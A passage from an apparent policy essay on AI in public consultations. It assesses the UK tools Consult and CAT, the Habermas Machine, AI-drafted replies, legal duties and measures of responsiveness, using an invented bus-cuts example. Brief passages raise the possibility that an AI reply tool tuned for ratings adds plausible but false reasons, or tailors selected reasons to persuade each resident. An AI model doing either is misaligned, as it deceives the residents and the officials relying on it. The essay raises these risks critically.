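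Distrust also gives a consulting body a reason to hide its use of AI, particularly in written replies, where this is easy. The University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* describes experiments in which more than 1,300 Americans were shown AI-written personal messages, such as an apology by email. Readers penalised the sender when they knew that AI had written the message. Most readers who weren't told never considered that AI might have written it, even if they used AI for their own writing. A council that signs its AI-drafted letters with an official's name would probably avoid the penalty.

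Crediting staff alongside the AI may not help an honest council much. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as less empathic when the label named AI as the author. The drop was nearly as large when the label named a human and AI together. If the same is true of consultations, a letter that truthfully says "drafted by AI and checked by our transport team" would do little better than one that credits only the AI.

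Rubin and colleagues found that suspicion alone lowers ratings, so concealing the use of AI could stop working as people become more suspicious. Officials who write their own letters would then get lower ratings too. One participant in Fulay and colleagues' study, who had voted without an interview or a display, already doubted that the other voters were real people: "AI's gotten so smart, you don't know."

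The larger weakness of this safeguard is that an AI label lowers people's ratings of a council whether the council is still open to persuasion or it signed its contract last month. A rule requiring every AI interviewer to identify itself would protect residents from one kind of deception. But it would not tell the bus passengers whether the six routes were still open for discussion, which they would need to know before deciding whether to spend 45 minutes talking about them.

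## What AI summaries pass on to the decision-maker

The councillors will read a report of perhaps ten pages rather than all 4,000 bus interviews, and anything left out of the report is unlikely to affect their votes. Suppose one interview is with a nurse at the city's kidney unit. She says she would accept losing route 2 only if the 9 p.m. bus on route 4 stays, because the last dialysis patients finish at 8.30 and eleven of them have no other way home.

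The nurse gave the council a fact that perhaps nobody else mentioned, and she attached a condition to her support for the cuts. Her answer also shows how much the bus matters to the patients and that she is speaking for other people. A summary for the councillors can leave out any of this.

### Finding the themes

Analysts traditionally read a sample of the answers, agree on a list of themes and sort all the answers into them. The UK government's Consult tool drafts the list from all the answers. It groups similar answers, produces a long list of themes and condenses it, and officials edit the result. The Department for Transport built its own tool, CAT, with the Alan Turing Institute. Horton (2026) reports in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that the department has rolled it out. CAT runs language models over the answers several times in shuffled order and merges the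 resulting lists of themes. It also collects "golden insights", rare points that could matter for policy.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes Consult's first trial on a live consultation, about regulating cosmetic procedures in Scotland. Six officials checked how Consult had sorted the answers. They used the label "Other", for a reason missing from the list of themes, 793 times, while Consult had used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added the label, Consult had recorded that the person gave no reason.

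Some of those labels were mistakes, and officials used others to mark general negativity. They later found that Consult's original long list had included most of the missing reasons, which were lost when the list was shortened and edited. The officials concluded that they should have trusted the AI's themes more and changed them less.

CAT's developers ran a stricter test, in which people and the software listed themes separately. According to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the software found 124 of the 165 themes people had identified, or 75%. The figure ranged from 57% to 85% depending on the question. Half of the software's themes matched nothing on the human lists. The department did not establish how many of these were good points that people had missed, how many were trivial and how many the AI had invented.

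In live use, officials read a random sample of answers to catch missing themes. In the department's worked example, reading 120 of 5,000 answers gives 95% confidence of finding all 15 themes, if each appears in at least 5% of answers. The nurse's fact about the dialysis patients appears in one interview out of 4,000, so a sample of 120 would have a 3% chance of including it. Whether the council learns of it therefore depends almost entirely on the software.

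Golden insights are meant for cases like hers. In live trials, CAT supplied 90% of the golden insights on the final lists that officials approved. But officials who had read only a sample could not know which rare points were missing, and the stricter test did not separate rare points from common ones. There may also be too many golden insights. A consultation on booking driving tests produced an average of 64 per question, so a busy official could still overlook the dialysis patients.

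### Sorting the answers

The software next decides which themes each answer mentions. Evaluators usually compare its choices with a person's using an *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the software misses a theme or adds a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer finds themes A, B and C in an answer and the software finds only A and B. The software's precision is 1, because everything it found was right, and its recall is 2/3, because it found two of the three themes. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 0.8.

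| Trial | Did reviewers see the AI's choices first? | F1, AI against people |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| CAT, historical and test data | No | 0.75 |
| CAT, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |

CAT scored much higher when reviewers corrected its work than when they sorted the answers independently. The two trials used different questions and reviewers, and the software improved between them, so starting from CAT's work doesn't explain the whole gap. But people who start from a plausible draft tend to leave it unchanged, and the department acknowledges this risk.

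The same problem affects the most impressive claim about Consult. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, studied a consultation on disability benefits in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. Its *Consult Evaluation* (2025) found that the software agreed with reviewers more closely (0.82) than two reviewers agreed with each other (0.71). But the reviewers were all editing Consult's draft. If two editors each change a different 20 items in a list of 100, each agrees with the draft on 80 items but with the other editor on only 60. The draft scores higher even if every change was an improvement. The two scores also came from different rounds, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes before the round that produced Consult's score.

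The UK government announced that, on the water sector review, Consult had agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But Consult had two chances to match, while each group had one. A third group of experts that agreed with each of the others 55% of the time would have matched at least one of them in up to 78% of cases, so most of the gap could come from the way the government counted. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and Consult still did slightly better, scoring 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.74 between the groups.

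The best evidence on whether software matches people comes from CAT's test data, because most of the human coders worked without seeing CAT's choices. The Department for Transport measured agreement using kappa, which allows for chance. Kappa was 0.56 between CAT and people, and 0.52 between one person and another. Most of these people were paid online workers whom the researchers had trained for the task. On the one question where two of the department's own researchers had sorted the same answers independently, they agreed with each other more (0.77) than CAT agreed with the human coding (0.60). That comparison used only 50 answers, so it justifies a larger test but does not prove that professionals are better.

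Consult missed themes more often than it assigned them wrongly. In the Scottish trial, officials added 1,671 themes that it had missed and removed 763 that it had wrongly assigned. In the benefits trial, they added almost three times as many as they removed. CAT sometimes read too much into an answer or mistook criticism for support. Its developers had hoped to flag doubtful cases using the probabilities that the language model gave to its own choices, but these were close to 100% every time, even when reviewers thought the choice was wrong.

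Software with a perfect F1 score could still omit the condition in the nurse's answer. It could correctly label the answer "access to healthcare" and "willing to accept some cuts", but these labels don't record the "only if" that connects them. The council could then count her among the supporters of its plan.

The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* cites research with higher error rates, in which AI tools for lawyers invented information 17% to 33% of the time. It also cites a public sector experiment in which AI lowered the quality of data analysis by 12%. Neither finding comes from a test of consultation software. The institute more convincingly warns that officials may stop checking a report that looks authoritative, which would make a 5% error rate more dangerous than it sounds.

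### Counting them

After sorting the answers to one question in the Scottish trial, Consult counted 318 under the most common theme and 277 under the next. Once officials had corrected the sorting, the second theme led by 329 to 250. Makinson and colleagues consider the effect on the rankings negligible, since no theme on that question moved more than one place. But they also describe the rankings as "the key driver of policy recommendations", and if that is right, a change in the top-ranked theme deserves more attention.

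The ranking test in the incubator's benefits evaluation excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, because small errors can change their rank a lot. This is statistically sensible, but in the bus consultation the same cutoff would exclude any theme that fewer than 200 residents mentioned.

The Department for Transport is more cautious about totals. People choose whether to respond, it explains in its guidance, so the share who mention a theme is not the share of the public who hold that view. Nor does a common theme necessarily matter more to a decision. The department advises officials to write "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt". CAT gives officials a margin of error for each percentage, but it reflects only how the totals might vary with a different set of respondents, not the software's mistakes in sorting responses.

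Totals also don't measure how strongly people feel. A resident who dislikes the idea of a city that closes at seven counts the same as one who will lose her job. Accounts of personal hardship may also be difficult to sort. In the benefits consultation, a campaign website collected answers to questions such as how losing a disability payment would affect people's lives. In the first round of checking, the F1 score between two reviewers was only about 0.48, and Consult's scores against them were 0.46 and 0.42. In a second round, with one reviewer per answer, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI finds this encouraging, but a score that nearly doubles between rounds probably depends a good deal on who is checking and how clear the themes are.

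The total number of responses does not show who sent them. The Scottish consultation received responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. A count gives a professional body with thousands of members the same weight as one customer. The Independent Water Commission's review avoided this problem by having experts read stakeholders' submissions directly. Its *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence* then set out the views of regulators, water companies, environmental groups and industry experts separately.

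With Consult and CAT, officials still write the final report and choose the quotations. This is the last stage at which the nurse's condition could be passed on to the councillors. An official who searches the interviews for "hospital" or "dialysis" may find it, but would have no reason to search based on the totals.

### What the public thinks of the checking

Nesta, a British research foundation, asked 144 people about Consult in 18 small-group discussions. *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports that 60% felt positive about the tool and 18% felt negative. Fewer (42%) were comfortable with the level of risk, and 34% were not. Many doubted that the tool could understand sarcasm, regional slang or strong emotion.

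Participants liked that Consult did a limited job under human supervision. When choosing up to three safeguards, 85% picked human oversight. Participants also wanted officials to check more of the answers on sensitive or local subjects. After the Scottish trial, however, the UK government announced that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response, although officials would still review the themes and how the answers were sorted.

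The obvious reason to check fewer answers is the time it takes. Officials in the benefits trial took a median of 19 seconds to check an answer, so 100,000 answers would take one person more than 500 hours. The Scottish officials also wanted to check fewer answers, though they did not yet trust the software enough to stop. The Scottish trial found many missed reasons in answers that the software had marked as giving none, so a reasonable compromise would be to check all of those answers and a sample of the rest.

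The discussions show how hard it is to tell whether the public has had any influence. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) reports an enjoyment score of 8.9 out of 10 for the sessions, and one participant felt they were "really helping to shape the future". Participants were uneasy about Consult's reliance on an OpenAI model, so Nesta recommended exploring alternatives. The developers replied that they were already testing some and that the discussions had confirmed they were "on the right lines". That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't show whether the 144 participants changed anything.

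### A system trained to win endorsement

Consult and CAT leave the wording of the summary to officials. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system, tries to write the statement that a group's members will most readily endorse. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how it works. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, where several helped build it.

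Each person first writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system then goes through these steps:

1. A language model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32, that try to express common ground.
2. A reward model reads each person's opinion and predicts how much that person would agree with each draft. This gives a predicted ranking for every member of the group.
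3. A voting rule combines the rankings, and the group sees the winner or a few of the leading drafts.
4. Members criticise the winning statement in writing. The system drafts revised versions and holds another simulated election.

In the experiments, members also ranked the leading drafts themselves, and the whole process took about 15 minutes per question. The developers trained the reward model on these rankings and the drafting model on statements that participants had rated highly. The simulated election contributed most to the system's success. A small, fairly old model trained on the rankings predicted preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model.

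The training involved 2,110 people in the UK, recruited through an online research platform, in groups of up to five. Participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those written by human mediators, and thought them more impartial. The AI took seconds to produce a statement, compared with minutes for the mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards. The developers, rather than an independent team, repeated the main findings with a demographically representative UK sample.

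The system's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave the minority more than its share. This suggests that the criticism stage protects people whose views the first draft neglected, at least in a group of five, where one objector is a fifth of the group. Tessler and colleagues have not shown the same for groups of thousands.

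The voting rule uses only the order in which each person would rank the statements, not how strongly they feel, because participants could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating. A passenger who would lose her job without the bus and one who would be mildly annoyed might rank the statements identically.

### Agreement and usefulness

Tessler and colleagues found their system's statements informative in small groups, but they warn that a system seeking endorsement from a large group might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The bus consultation shows why statements written for a larger group could be less informative.

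Suppose the council can keep or end each of the six evening services, which gives 64 possible decisions. An AI drafts five statements, and residents' views on them follow. All figures are invented.

| Statement | Residents who agree | Decisions it rules out, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport should be fair and affordable | 94% | 0 |
| Keep at least one of the six evening services | 73% | 1 |
| Keep the 9 p.m. bus on route 4 | 38% | 32 |
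| Keep the 9 p.m. bus on route 2 | 35% | 32 |
| End all six and spend the money on daytime buses | 27% | 63 |

If the AI reports whichever statement most people agree with, the councillors will learn that residents want transport to be fair and affordable. They could use this to justify keeping every bus, because people need to get home, or ending every bus, because that would hold down fares. Residents could also sincerely approve of the summary and give it excellent scores in a survey asking whether it reflected their views.

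Ranking the statements, as in the Habermas Machine, does not necessarily prevent this. Suppose the second statement is left out, and every resident ranks their own specific proposal first and the vague statement second. In head-to-head votes, the vague statement beats route 4 by 62% to 38%, route 2 by 65% to 35%, and ending all six by 73% to 27%. The Schulze method, the voting rule that Tessler and colleagues give as their example, always chooses a statement that beats every rival head-to-head, so the vague statement wins even though it is nobody's first choice and the AI has predicted everyone's preferences perfectly. Training the system harder to win endorsement could make the problem worse through overoptimisation.

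If the second statement, "Keep at least one of the six evening services", is put back, the 73% who want to keep a bus would probably prefer it to the vague statement about fairness, so it would win by 73% to 27%. It rules out only one of the 64 possible decisions, but that decision is the council's actual plan. Broad agreement can therefore be very useful when the statement bears on a choice the council is about to make. Residents can endorse such a statement only if the AI drafts it.

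The overall percentages still don't show who needs which bus. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 residents use route 4 in the evening, and 380 of them want to keep the 9 p.m. bus, as do 1,140 of the other 3,600 residents. Support is then 95% among evening passengers and 32% among everyone else. The summary would show only the overall figure of 38%, which might make the bus look unpopular.

A council could reduce these problems with little effort. It could limit the competition to statements that rule out at least one option it is seriously considering, and report support among the people most affected alongside the overall figure. It should also publish the popular statements that lost, because a disagreement over which bus service to save is more useful to councillors than unanimous support for fairness.

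### What AI can add to a summary

Human summaries can be bland too. When the Department for Transport tried CAT on old consultations, it found that staff had used themes as general as "Benefits (general)", where CAT listed the individual benefits. Staff sometimes analyse only a sample of a very large consultation, whereas CAT processes every answer. The department's guidance suggests drawing up the list of themes from 100 to 200 answers. Even a sample of 200 of the 4,000 bus interviews would have only a 5% chance of including the nurse's, but software that reads them all could find it.

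The Scottish officials thought Consult's themes were less biased than their own would have been, because the tool drew them from the answers rather than from what officials expected to read. Neither Consult nor CAT has shown a clear bias against particular groups when sorting answers. In the benefits trial, Consult's F1 score was 0.82 both for people with a disability and for people without one, and CAT's accuracy varied little with age, education or first language. But the CAT check used people recruited online, only seven of whom had no formal qualifications, so it is weak evidence of how well CAT sorts answers from residents who struggle with written English.

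The strongest protection against a bad summary may be to let the people whose views it summarises correct it, as Dembrane does and as Fulay and colleagues did. In the Habermas Machine experiments, statements revised in response to criticism received more approval than the first versions, even after the researchers accounted for people's extra time and effort.

For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest building a summary in layers. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI finds common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level and see where a point was dropped. But each layer can also lose concerns that many people share. If one person at every table depends on a night bus, the first round might leave out their concern even though it affects 100 people.

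More simply, the bus council could send each resident the themes the AI assigned to her interview before the vote and ask whether anything important was missing. The nurse would see "willing to accept some cuts" and could write back that she accepts them only if the 9 p.m. bus on route 4 stays.

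## How decisions are explained to the people consulted

Suppose the nurse's correction reaches the councillors, but they still vote to end all six evening services. The council has to explain the decision to her. A useful reply states what the council understood her to mean, what it changed as a result, what it left alone, and why. The Consultation Institute's *AI in Public Consultation* calls for much the same, including an account of how public input shaped the outcome "or the reasons why it did not".

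### Two letters to the nurse

The council could write to her like this:

> You told us that eleven dialysis patients finish at 8.30 and need the 9 p.m. bus on route 4. The hospital confirmed this. Keeping the bus would cost £90,000 a year, so we are ending it, but we will spend £20,000 on a shared taxi for these patients. The committee discussed your point on 4 March, before it voted.

Or it could write this:

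> Thank you for speaking so movingly about the patients in your care. We know how much a safe journey home means after a long day of treatment. Your insight has been invaluable as we plan a transport network for the whole city. Evening services on all six routes will end on 1 June.

The second letter is warmer, restating her concern before announcing the original plan. She would have trouble proving any of it wrong, because all it says about her influence is that her insight was "invaluable". The first letter contains several claims she can check. She can ask the hospital whether anyone rang, look for the taxi in the budget and read the minutes for 4 March. She can also challenge the £90,000 figure if it sounds too high for one bus.

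A council can give a specific reply even when it concedes nothing. If there is no money for a taxi, it can say so. If it signed the bus contract before the interviews began, that is the most important thing to tell her, though few councils would want to admit it. A good reply doesn't have to be personal either. If three hundred people made the same point about late shifts, the council can publish one answer for all of them.

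### When an explanation helps and when it backfires

Most research on explanations comes from workplaces. *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) reviews two decades of it. In an early experiment by Bies and Shapiro, business students read about a manager's questionable conduct, and half also read an excuse for it. Those who read the excuse thought the manager was fairer. In a follow-up, students recalled a time when their own boss had turned down a request. Those who thought the boss's explanation was better also thought the boss was fairer and reported less resentment.

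An explanation seems to help whether or not people have had a say. In *Beyond 'Voice'*, Bies cites evidence for this and adds a survey of 102 employed people. Having a say, getting a justification and believing the decision-maker was sincere were each associated with higher fairness ratings. The survey can't show which came first, since people who already like their boss may be more likely to think the boss is sincere.

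Researchers distinguish explanations by what the speaker admits.

| | Admits that harm was done? | Accepts responsibility? | Bus example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse | Yes | No | "The government cut our grant." |
| Justification | No, or plays it down | Yes | "The savings will pay for care at home." |
| Apology | Yes | Yes | "We are sorry. This will make your evenings harder." |

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, combined 54 samples and found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report that excuses did better than justifications. That gives a council some reason to blame the government even when the council had a choice. However, people in another experiment thought a manager who shifted responsibility was friendlier but a weaker leader.

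Explanations work only if people find them adequate and sincere. In Greenberg's experiments, it helped to detail how and why a decision was made and to show sensitivity towards the recipient, and doing both worked best. A bad explanation can be worse than none. Bobocel and Farrell found that observers thought a diversity policy less fair when it came with an inadequate excuse than when it came with no explanation. Skarlicki, Folger and Gee gave people bad news with a polite message or an apology but no substance. These people felt more unfairly treated than those who got no message, and were more likely to suspect manipulation.

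This is the best evidence that the nurse's second letter could backfire. It is also a reason to doubt that an AI tool tuned for good ratings would keep writing such letters. The easiest way for the tool to raise its ratings would be to add plausible reasons, whether or not they were the council's actual reasons.

The experiments measured whether an explanation seemed adequate, not whether it was true. Bobocel and Zdaniuk note that researchers have warned managers from the start not to assume an explanation can cover up a deception. That warning is less reassuring for a consultation than for an office, because employees see their boss every day and can compare what they have been told, whereas a bus passenger may get one letter from a council she has never dealt with before.

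Some people will not accept even a good explanation. In a study by Davidson and Friedman, an excuse did not reduce the sense of injustice among Black respondents who read about the mistreatment of a Black person. The researchers attributed this partly to the respondents' own experience of injustice. If a council has long ignored a neighbourhood, a well-written letter is unlikely to satisfy the people who live there.

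### A different reason for each resident

An official who spent 15 minutes on each of 4,000 replies would need 1,000 hours. A language model could draft them all overnight and address what each resident had said, which would be an improvement. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report that job applicants respond more to explanations that contain information about their own case, although one study found that such information strengthened bad reactions as well as good ones.

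The same tool could also choose which reasons to give each person. Suppose the council can defend the cuts in three ways: the savings will pay for care at home, the buses run half empty, and they burn diesel. The AI interviewer has learned that one passenger's mother needs a carer and that another passenger worries about air pollution. The first gets a letter about care and the second a letter about diesel. Both letters are true, but if the council cut the buses mainly because the bus company had demanded more money, neither passenger has learned the main reason, and the council has used what they told it to persuade them. To prevent this, the council can write down its reasons when it votes and give them to everyone in the same order of importance. The AI can then add an answer to each person's own point.

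The closest experiment to this situation concerned letters from American legislators. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) describes how Kreps and Jakesch showed people different replies to a constituent's message and asked whether the legislator could be trusted. Some replies were written by a person, some by AI alone, and some by AI under human supervision, while others were generic boilerplate. Only some participants learned which replies AI had drafted. The boilerplate did badly, while AI replies with human involvement increased trust. The GovLab is enthusiastic but asks whether better replies will make politicians more willing to act on what people tell them. The experiment compared only ways of replying, so it couldn't answer that question.

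AI can also change what people think of a policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. AI moved their ratings by about 14 points more than a chat about something else did. Elite debaters, some of them world champions, moved them by 8 to 10 points, even with cash prizes and coaching.

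The AI's advantage apparently came from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and people were barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the claims were false. More claims may persuade better because a longer list is more likely to include the argument a particular person finds convincing, though the researchers did not test this separately. If so, a council that had already interviewed each resident might need only one or two arguments for each.

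*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 American voters were given a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support by about one percentage point, a change that could be due to chance. A single conversation that openly argued against people's views moved support by 21 points.

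The hidden campaign did badly partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. Four in ten of the people it was supposed to persuade never had a conversation that mentioned it. A consultation reply is more like the open conversation in this respect, since the resident is waiting to hear about the buses. But a letter is much shorter than a conversation, and people who need a bus to get to work probably hold firmer views about it than most Americans do about basic income.

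The AI's persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. A short-lived effect may still be enough for a council that only needs residents to stay calm until the new timetable starts.

None of these experiments tested replies to a consultation. Nobody has measured whether a tailored letter makes people accept a decision they opposed, or whether it makes them overestimate their influence. Researchers could easily test this by holding the decision constant, varying the letter, and asking people afterwards what they think their comments changed.

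### What the law requires

The Gunning principles require UK public bodies to consider people's answers conscientiously, but don't mention replying to the people who gave them. In a 2014 case, the UK Supreme Court said the purposes of fair consultation are to improve decisions, to spare people a sense of injustice, and to respect democracy. The warm letter could spare the nurse a sense of injustice without improving the decision.

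A dispute about traffic in south London shows how a court judges whether a council has considered objections. Lambeth Council wanted to restrict through traffic in West Dulwich, and 67.5% of the responses to its survey expressed unhappiness. A residents' association sent a critical letter, which the council at first did not consider. After a threat of legal action, officers identified 12 issues in the letter and answered them all over 12 pages, but still recommended the scheme. The High Court (2025) called this answer "commendably comprehensive" and found nothing wrong with it.

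Residents had also given a councillor a 53-page presentation with accident data and the results of new surveys. Lambeth council forwarded it to two officers, but neither wrote the report on which the decision was based, and that report didn't mention the presentation. The judge ruled the decision unlawful because the council had not considered this relevant evidence, not because it had gone against most of the people who responded.

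The ruling also shows that a consultation can be flawed and still lawful. Residents had complained that many survey questions asked how to carry out the scheme, not whether to. Officers had described an angry public meeting as a chance for people to look at the plans and ask questions, a description the judge called "a masterclass in selective partial reporting". Neither failing made the consultation unlawful, because a court will intervene in how a body consults only if something has gone "clearly and radically wrong". The law firm Sharpe Pritchard, in its commentary *Lessons in public consultation*, doubts that councils must consider every reasoned letter they receive, for example when they have chosen to consult only certain groups.

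In the United States, federal agencies must consider and answer significant public comments, popular or not, before they finalise a rule. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* explains that agencies look for substantive and technical information, and that the law generally doesn't require them to count opinions. If a federal agency were cutting the buses, the nurse's fact about the dialysis patients would be the kind of comment it should answer, even if nobody else raised it.

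Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that an agency would risk breaching its duty to consider comments if it had a language model answer them and then simply approved the result. They cite a federal appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the same duty. Their example is a plan from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which allowed 0.01 seconds of human review per comment, or under 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.

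Ascher and Lewis concede that agencies may never go this far. The Environmental Protection Agency says that people still supervise its use of AI to sort comments. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Former officials told Lee that courts could overturn rules made with such tools. Sorting comments by sentiment is also poorly suited to meeting a duty to answer their substance, because an opponent who has found a mistake in the costings would get the same label as one who is only angry.

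### An answer that nobody thought about

No known ruling in either country concerns AI-drafted replies to a consultation. In the UK, the closest recent case is about extradition. Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* (2026) describes how prosecutors cited legal authorities that did not exist, and how their use of AI was examined at the hearing. The court still upheld the extradition orders.

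But AI-drafted replies could weaken the kind of evidence that decided the Lambeth case. The judge inferred that nobody had considered the presentation partly because the officers' report didn't mention it. Until recently, a detailed answer was reasonable evidence of thought, because someone had to read a document to answer it. Lambeth could now give the 53-page presentation to a language model and attach a point-by-point rebuttal to the report within minutes. A court that saw only the report might find the rebuttal as comprehensive as the 12-page answer, even if no official had read the presentation or the rebuttal.

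Comparing dates may reveal that some replies don't reflect what the decision-makers considered. UK courts are wary of explanations that a public body produces after its decision, because those explanations can't have influenced it. If the council's software wrote to the nurse about her patients a week after the vote, and nothing from before the vote mentions them, the letter is no evidence that the councillors knew about them. The Consultation Institute advises public bodies to record when they used AI and how they checked its work. It warns that if an AI summary omits or distorts what people said, the body has not met its duty to consider their views, however good the report looks.

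Officials could write empty replies, like the boilerplate in Kreps and Jakesch's experiment, long before language models existed. AI could make real consideration easier by finding every distinct objection in 4,000 interviews and showing which ones the council has not answered. Whether it does depends a good deal on its instructions. Ascher and Lewis point out that a stubborn official can still change their mind, whereas an AI system told to defend a plan may be unable to admit that a critic is right.

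A council could have the software draft replies before the vote and mark any objection it cannot answer well. An official would have to check the other replies, since language models can produce a convincing defence of almost anything. If nobody can explain how dialysis patients will get home without the bus, the councillors would find out while they could still keep it.

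## Measuring whether public input changed a decision

Suppose the councillors decide to keep the 9 p.m. bus on route 4 after all. The nurse will probably think she saved it. But the hospital's chief executive may have phoned the council leader that week, or the council may always have meant to give one bus back. Measuring the effect of her interview would require knowing how the council would have voted without it.

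### The decision that never happened

Let D(x) be the decision a consulting body makes after receiving input x, and D(x′) the decision it would have made after receiving different input, x′. The body is responsive to the difference between x and x′ if D(x) and D(x′) differ. In the bus case, x is the 4,000 interviews that residents gave. If the council would have ended all six services whether residents hated the plan or loved it, D(x) and D(x′) are the same, and residents' opinions of the plan did not affect the decision.

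The result depends on which x′ one chooses, because a council could respond to a single important fact but not to how many people object. Leaving out only the nurse's interview tests for the first kind of response, and leaving out 1,000 objections that repeat what other residents said tests for the second.

Decisions also depend partly on luck, such as which councillors turn up, so it is better to compare the probability of an outcome with and without the input. If the bus had a 70% chance of being kept with the nurse's interview and a 20% chance without it, her interview raised that chance by 50 percentage points, even if the vote went against her.

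Researchers cannot observe both decisions, because the council votes once and cannot redo the vote without knowledge of the interviews. They therefore need a substitute for D(x′).

One substitute is the body's position before it heard from anyone. Before the first interview, the council could write down which services it intends to end and how sure it is. If it lists six and ends four, something changed its mind, but the cause may have been a fall in fuel prices rather than the consultation. A council that expects outsiders to make this comparison could also list two services it never meant to cut, so that it appears responsive. US federal agencies routinely leave a similar record because they publish a draft rule before inviting comments on it.

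Researchers can also compare many similar decisions to see whether councils that face strong objections drop planned cuts more often than councils that face weak ones. If they do, the objections may be the reason, but the comparison can mislead because people choose when to object. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns in US rulemaking, suggests that groups may consider their chances of success when deciding whether to campaign. If they mostly campaign when they expect to win, their campaigns will look more effective than they are.

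Random assignment avoids this problem because chance determines who hears what. Malesky and Taussig randomly chose which firms in Vietnam to invite, so their study shows how an invitation affects firms but not how comments affect a ministry. Measuring the effect on a council would require randomly varying what councillors read. Few councils would agree to hide residents' views from councillors who are about to vote, and doing so would probably be unlawful in the UK. But a council could give the summary to a random half of its councillors first, ask all of them for a provisional view, and then give the summary to the other half before the vote. Testers can also run altered interviews through the AI tools to see whether the summary changes, though this doesn't show whether the vote would change.

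### What happened to 611 proposals in Spain

Most research measures *uptake*, the share of participants' proposals that appears in the final decision, because it is much easier to observe than responsiveness. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 611 proposals from 39 local consultations held in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid between 2007 and 2011. The consultations included advisory councils, long-term planning exercises and participatory budgets, in which residents help decide how to spend part of a town's money.

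The researchers sampled up to 20 proposals from each consultation. In 2014 they traced what had happened to each one through official documents, press reports, blogs and 162 interviews with officials, politicians, participants and others. A proposal scored 1 if the town carried it out, 0.5 if the town changed it significantly or did only part of it, and 0 if the town did nothing, even if it had formally accepted the proposal. A proposal for a weekday activity scored 0.5 if the town ran the activity only at weekends.

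After excluding cases in which key informants contradicted each other, the researchers found that towns had fully carried out 36% of the proposals, changed or partly carried out about 32%, and rejected or abandoned the rest. The researchers then estimated how much each feature of a proposal or consultation affected the chance that a town would fully carry out the proposal.

| | Chance with this feature | Chance without it |
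|---|---|---|
| Strong support from both governing politicians and civil servants | 46% | 17% |
| Low cost (compared with high cost) | 49% | 24% |
| Outside funding available | 49% | 31% |
| In line with the town's existing policy | 42% | 26% |
| Proposed through a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |
| Facilitators, outside consultants and good information (compared with none of these) | 45% | 24% |

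A town's size, wealth and earlier experience of public participation made no detectable difference.

Two-thirds of proposals fully or partly succeeded, far more than the reputation of consultations would suggest, but this figure probably overstates residents' influence. Towns favoured cheap proposals that officials already liked, and Font and colleagues think many of these would probably have gone ahead without any consultation. The 17% figure is more informative because it covers proposals that lacked strong support from the politicians, the civil servants or both, so the town's own wishes explain those successes less well.

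The researchers could study only consultations that left records, and the worst ones may leave none. They also relied heavily on officials' memories of events from three to seven years earlier. If officials tend to remember supporting whatever the town ended up doing, the true gap is smaller than the one between 46% and 17%.

Participatory budgets may have done well because the towns had already set the money aside and because selected residents often oversee the spending. A council that wants to keep its promises more reliably could copy both features without changing how it interviews people.

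### Comments on American rules

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments on them from 1994 to 2001. They concluded that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. Businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of commenters.

Businesses may succeed because they send more evidence. For 22 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), *Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) compared mass campaigns with detailed comments from companies and other organisations. In a mass campaign, an organisation's supporters send identical or nearly identical letters. The study covered 1,049 campaigns, with a median of 285 letters each, and a random sample of 417 detailed comments.

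Two people independently compared each draft rule with the final version on five points:

- how many businesses or facilities it covered
- how many activities or substances it covered
- how strict its limits were
- when it took effect
- how much monitoring and reporting it required

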